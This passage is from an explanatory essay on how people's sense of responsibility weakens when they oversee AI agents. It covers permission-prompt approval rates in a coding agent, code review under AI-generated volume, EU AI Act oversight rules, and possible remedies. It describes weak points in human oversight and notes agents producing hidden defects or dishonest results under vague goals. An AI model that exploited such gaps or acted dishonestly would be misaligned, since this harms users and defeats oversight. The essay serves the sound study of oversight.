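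Longin and colleagues conclude that a driver shares responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary device. The evidence is convincing for the machine's responsibility rating, which did not rise when an active warning device without AI replaced the assistant. The evidence is weaker for the driver's rating, which the ordinary device still lowered by 17 points (interval 6 to 29), although the researchers' statistical model did not find this effect significant. The AI lowered the driver's rating by 28 points, which is not clearly different from the ordinary device's effect.

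### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe accidents involving automated systems in which responsibility falls on a person who had only limited control over what the system did. She borrowed the term from cars, where the crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

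Elish developed the concept from well-known accidents and the media coverage of them. It concerns the responsibility that others assign to an operator, whatever the operator feels. An operator may have felt barely involved before the accident and still receive most of the blame afterwards. Another may blame herself for years even though an inquiry has cleared her.

The concept also implies that the blame is misplaced, so testing it requires knowing how much control the operator had. The bank stories left this open, so they show that people assign more responsibility to a human when the partner is an AI, but not that they assign too much. Carro and Lagnado's stories specify more of what each party did, and their results suggest that people do not automatically blame the nearest human. Participants blamed the user less when the AI chose the crime, and less still when the story included a negligent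 developer. If readers of news reports respond in the same way, the operator may become a crumple zone partly because reports leave out the people who built the system.

### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the evidence for lower responsibility comes from comparing work with a machine to work without one. People report less control over a balloon when a robot could also stop it, and cadets feel less responsible with an AI's recommendation than with a display alone. Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI teammate with a human one and have no condition in which the employee works alone. Both sets of findings could be right if people feel most responsible alone, less responsible with an AI and least responsible with a colleague.

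Kirchkamp and Strobel come closest to testing this. They compared deciding alone, with a person and with a computer, and found that participants felt less responsible with either partner, by about the same amount. The 95% interval for the difference between the partners runs from 9 points lower with the computer to 4 points higher, so a rise of 10 points is unlikely in their experiment. This doesn't contradict the bank studies, because participants rated their own responsibility and not their share. The computer also imitated earlier participants' choices, so it may have seemed as free as a person.

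In another of their results, however, participants felt about 19 points more responsible for the second player's earnings when a computer made that player's choice (95% interval 7 to 31). This makes sense because the second player had no say and depended on the participant and the computer. Commanders also felt more responsible with a robot than with a human executant in one of the two shock experiments that compared them. So people making real decisions can feel more responsible when working with a machine than with a person, though not consistently.

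Another weakness of the bank studies is that no participant had worked with the AI or made a mistake. Accepting blame in a story has no consequences, whereas a real employee who accepts it might lose her job. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said, not whether those people would report an error, apologise or accept a penalty. They also did not preregister the studies.

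A single experiment could settle most of this. Participants would assess real loan applications alone, with a human partner or with an AI partner. Both partners would give the same recorded answers, and everyone would know who had the final say. A wrong decision would cost another participant money. Each participant would then rate her own responsibility and her partner's on separate scales, and could give up some of her earnings to compensate the person who lost money. Observers would read the full record and rate both partners on the same scales.

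If working with an AI makes people accept more responsibility, participants should rate their own responsibility higher with the AI than with a person, and perhaps pay more compensation. If they rate themselves the same in both cases and only rate the AI lower than the human partner, the larger share in the bank stories does not mean that they accept more. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the experiment would need roughly 250 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

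## What the findings predict for people who oversee AI systems

The experiments predict different problems for people who oversee AI systems, depending on their job. The table pairs five of these jobs with the experiments that most resemble them. "Support" means how well the experiments back the prediction for that job, not how large the effect would be.

| Role | Closest experiment | Predicted feeling | Predicted conduct | Support | Finding that points the other way |
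|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves an agent's proposed action | Flight simulator, where the software chose and entered the heading and the person only engaged it | Less agency than when deciding alone | Approves some harmful actions | Moderate for feeling (13 people); moderate for conduct, from studies of machine advice | Wrong labels did not significantly worsen trainee officers' decisions to shoot |
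| Monitors a running system and may stop it | Flight simulator under full automation; drivers using cruise control | Little agency over what the system does | Notices faults late and is slow to take over | Moderate for each; weak for a link between them | In an obstacle task, people felt more agency when the system decided |
| Is one of several reviewers | Simulated chemical plant with a crewmate | No clear change | Checks less if nobody can tell who checked what | Moderate for conduct | In a letter search, pairs found far more targets than individuals |
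| Sets goals for agents | Ghost game by Didion and colleagues; die-roll delegation | Feels less like the cause if the instruction is vague | Accepts more dishonest results from a vague goal | Good for feeling in a simple game; moderate for conduct | People who wrote their own instructions asked for little cheating |
| Passes on an AI's instruction | Relaying an experimenter's orders to give shocks | Less responsible than a person who decides | Passes on most instructions, including some she would not have given | Good for orders from a human; untested for orders from an AI | 20 of 88 people refused to relay some shocks |

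Someone asked to relay an instruction will probably relay it and feel less responsible for it, but no experiment has shown that she would refuse if she felt more responsible.

### Approving commands

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and takes steps such as running commands or reading files. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a risky step. The flight simulator experiment closely resembles this situation, but it measured how people felt, not whether they would have caught a bad heading.

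Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. How careful those users are depends on how many of the harmful prompts they reject. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic now offers as "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

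Adding the human check to the automated one would have stopped few additional commands. The automated check let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of those. Together, the testers and the software would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the software alone. Testers who knew that software had already screened a command might have looked even less closely.

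Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so users working on real projects may be more careful. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least.

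Even if repetition caused the fall, that isn't evidence of diffusion of responsibility. A person who has seen 50 harmless prompts may stop reading the next one while still believing the decision is entirely hers. Anthropic didn't ask the testers how responsible they felt, or tell some of them that nobody else would check.

Users do reject some of what an agent proposes, including 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may read plans more carefully than other proposals because plans come up less often and concern what the user wants. But a user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

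Developers' accounts also suggest that people treat code and commands differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not reliably different. Someone can therefore review the finished code carefully and still approve, without close review, a command that deletes data or reads passwords. Reviewing the code may not reveal these effects, because they may never appear in it.

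Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may run into more incidents, so the gap probably doesn't mean that knowing about problems makes people careless.

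People can miss errors for reasons other than inattention. In a controlled study described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Making these participants feel more responsible might have led them to run more checks, but not necessarily better ones.

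### Watching and interrupting

Other users let the agent work and step in only when something looks wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, or users may find them harder to notice.

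Wu and colleagues cite records from Claude Code in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Even so, the records don't show the drop in interruptions that we would expect if handing over control made people disengage. However, they can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

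Research on self-driving cars gives some reason to doubt that a weak sense of agency keeps monitors from acting. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes studies of what influences a driver's decision to take back control. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware of the situation. They generally said they accepted responsibility, and their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take over.

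The article nonetheless suggests that many users may "shun responsibility to intervene". Its findings fit the simpler explanation that people who trust the car stop watching the road. But these studies relied on stated intentions, and a driver's intention to take over may not reliably predict how fast she brakes.

The distinction between approving and monitoring is becoming more important. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Users who once clicked "approve" now mostly watch, or read the result afterwards. They no longer make dozens of decisions that they were making badly, but people who monitor often notice faults late.

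### Reviewing more code than people can read

Code review offers better records of what people do. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues examine it before it is added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI.

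| | Before the surge in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. The smaller share of pull requests receiving comments may therefore reflect a heavier workload, though it also looks like what the loafing experiments predict when people are joined by another checker, here an automated one.

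These reviewers seem to have put in about the same effort and spread it over twice as much code, so they may not have been loafing. Based on the published shares, the total number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. The company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate.

Reviewers were not more lenient with AI-written code changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to receive a human review. The AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. This counts against the idea that reviewers trusted the AI more than they trusted their colleagues, although AI-authored changes may also have been more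 complex in ways the comparison didn't capture.

It is unclear what the missing reviews would have caught. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-authored changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps many of the missing reviews would have been of little use. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, so any harm may not have appeared yet.

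Studies of public projects offer mixed evidence on how much people review AI-generated code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place, and people often steered the agent instead of giving a separate assessment. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

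Both results can be true if people review fewer AI-generated changes but work harder on the ones they do review. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored changes less, but the checks they reported using were largely the same for human and AI authors. Lower trust therefore doesn't guarantee a different kind of review.

These findings all come from software, where a team can often reverse a bad change. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading or a clerk who stops a family's benefits may be unable to undo the mistake. That may make them more careful, but Wu and colleagues found that developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

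### Setting goals and passing on instructions

The die-roll experiments suggest that people who set a vague goal may accept dishonest results they would not have asked for explicitly. Developers who delegate work seem to want less vagueness. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, but they had no dishonest profit to gain. The manager who tells a sales agent to "increase renewals" is more like the participants with the profit dial, because if the agent asked for clarification, she might have to say whether misleading customers is acceptable.

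Showing the user a plan before the agent starts would turn the vague goal into specific steps, and people judge themselves more responsible for outcomes they have specified. Users of Claude Code often reject plans, which suggests that they use this chance to correct the agent. It doesn't show that they would reject a profitable but dishonest plan.

A manager who passes on an AI's instruction might feel less responsible because the software made the decision, or more responsible because no other human did. The existing evidence is mixed. People who relayed an experimenter's orders felt less responsible than people who made the decisions, but the experimenter was a person who could share the blame. In the stories about a bank, participants gave a human employee a larger share of responsibility when the teammate was an AI. Researchers could test this by having people relay the same orders from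 a person and from an AI.

### One person and many agents

The laboratory tasks are much simpler than supervising several agents. A participant typically deals with one machine and one action, and learns the outcome within seconds. An overseer may have several agents working at once on tasks that take hours, and the effect of a mistake may appear days later in a part of the system the overseer has never opened.

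Suppose ten agents each ask for approval every two minutes. Their overseer gets five requests a minute and can spend 12 seconds on each if she does nothing else. She would miss a lot even if she felt fully responsible for every agent. Wu and colleagues found that 58% of developers rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

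More agents might also weaken the overseer's sense of agency. In an earlier key-press experiment, a heavy memory load weakened binding among people who responded to a computer's prompts, and a busy approver works in roughly the same way. But the experiments with the robots Cozmo and Panda each used a single machine. They can't show whether people feel less responsible with ten agents than with one, in the way that people were less ready to help when more bystanders were present.

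Whether overseeing more agents makes a person feel less responsible may depend on what the agents do. Ten agents writing separate programs give the overseer more work, but none of them can take over her job of checking. If some of the agents review the others' work, she has a reason to leave the checking to them. An experiment to test this would have to vary the number of agents separately from whether one of them reviews the others' work, and keep the number of requests per minute constant.

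### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to decide on public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, designers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the evidence from software applies to Article 14 only by analogy.

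The requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed several obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

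Article 14 names automation bias and requires that the people assigned to oversight be able "to remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since training people to recognise automation bias did not help them notice problems that the automation had failed to flag.

The article also requires that overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output. Some displays help, such as one that showed an obstacle-avoidance system's confidence level. Others mainly make people more confident in their checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If a company had only asked its overseers whether the interface helped,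 they would have said yes, and the company would have missed the lack of improvement in accuracy.

Overseers must also be able to override the system and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. They need these powers to correct the system, but a stop button helps only if they notice the problem in time. It can limit the harm from an agent that works through thousands of files over an hour, but not from a command that deletes a database in a second. An employee who must clear forty cases before lunch may also lack the time to decide whether to override each one, even if she has the right to do so.

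The strictest provision concerns remote biometric identification, for example software that matches a face in a crowd to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The reason is the serious consequences of an incorrect match, according to a recital in the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

"Separately" is the most important word here, because inspectors kept up their effort when they could not see each other's results but often checked less after a highly reliable colleague. The provision should work better if the second person doesn't know what the first decided, though the article doesn't say this explicitly. Two officers who look at the same two similar faces may still make the same mistake, and the redundancy calculation showed that extra effort can't remove an error both are bound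 to make.

Requiring two confirmations also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each officer independently rejects 10% of correct matches, together they will reject 19%. This may be acceptable for a law meant to protect people from wrongful identification. The provision does not protect against the software failing to recognise someone, because the officers verify only the matches it produces.

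The two-person rule has an exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. These are among the settings where a false match can do the most damage and where officers are likely to be short of time. If a system is exempted because checks take too long, the experiments suggest that the one remaining officer needs more time for each match.

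### Testing the remedies

The best-supported remedy is to make people accountable for accuracy. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid. But in the earlier study of pilots, telling people they were accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps professional pilots already feel accountable, so telling them so adds little.

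What people have to answer for seems to matter. The software company that He and colleagues studied judged its progress by the number of merged pull requests, and a reviewer could help raise that number by approving quickly. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. This is sensible, but a target for the number of comments could lead reviewers to write pointless ones. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be harder to inflate.

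Planting errors might also help reviewers directly. People often miss things they rarely see, and an overseer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has had no practice at refusing one. Anthropic used fake dangerous prompts only to measure how often people caught them. Showing overseers these prompts every week would make errors less rare. Telling each overseer how she did would provide individual feedback, which kept people's effort up in the monitoring experiments. None of the studies described here tested this on people who supervise AI agents.

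Another proposal is for overseers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which would at least show when the machine had changed their minds. But this doesn't prevent deference. In the simulated missile strikes, participants first judged whether each target was an enemy, yet they reversed most of their judgements when a robot disagreed at random. Judging first may still have reduced the number of reversals, since the experiment had no group that saw the robot's opinion first for comparison. The remedy also suits a radiologist, who can read an X-ray before the software does, better than a developer, who can't assess a command before the agent proposes it.

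The seizure experiment suggests that naming one responsible person should help when people would otherwise wait for one another. Individual feedback might have the same effect without removing the other reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* found that reviewers wanted clear human accountability for AI-generated changes, and proposes experiments on statements of ownership.

Naming one person on the form as responsible removes only one of the reasons for not checking. That person can still think the software is better than she is, or that it has already done the work. Her colleagues may also check less once they know the decision is hers. If she catches 80% of errors and her colleagues used to catch half of the rest, the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 80% when they stop checking.

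Didion and colleagues recommend pauses for reflection, which are untested. If these pauses appear fifty times a day, people could click through them without thinking, as they do with permission prompts. People might pay more attention if prompts appeared less often and only for decisions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, but its experiment gives no evidence that they would do this well, because it tested people during a stream of routine requests.

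Giving people something concrete to examine looks more promising. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. But careful people may be more likely both to inspect changes and to review sensitive actions closely. A trial could show half of the approvers exactly which files a command would alter and then count how many dangerous commands each group stopped.

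### Responsibility without control

A serious objection to all remedies that make overseers feel more responsible is that many overseers have little control over what the system does. If a company gives a clerk 12 seconds per decision and tells her that she is accountable for each one, it has chosen in advance who will take the blame without improving oversight. Elish calls a person in the clerk's position a moral crumple zone.

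The strain on overseers is also a reason for caution. Wu and colleagues found that developers who had more difficulty monitoring agents alongside other work were less satisfied and more inclined to doubt their way of working. These are correlations, but telling such people that every failure is their responsibility is unlikely to make them feel better.

Responsibility doesn't have to mean blame. *MIT Sloan Management Review* draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas to separate legal liability and moral accountability from a sense of responsibility, which includes thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others. An overseer can take responsibility for reading a file properly without accepting that she caused everything the system did. To encourage careful reading without suggesting that overseers caused everything, researchers can tell them that someone will examine how they checked, instead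 of punishing them for bad outcomes.

This answer works only if she can check. Her sense of responsibility should match her actual control rather than be as strong as possible. People seem able to adjust it this way, since commanders in the shock experiments felt much less responsible when the agent could ignore their choice. If an overseer rates her responsibility as low, that may therefore be a useful warning that she has little control. Before trying to raise the rating, her employer should find out whether she has the time, information and authority to change the result.

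The remedies that make oversight fairer mostly also make it more effective. Holding approvers accountable can improve their checking only when they are able to check carefully, which is also when it is fair to hold them accountable. If a company knows that its approvers catch one dangerous command in twenty by the end of a long session, it can shorten the session, cut the number of prompts or have software screen them. If it does none of these, the managers who set the workload bear more responsibility for the next missed command than the person who clicked "approve".
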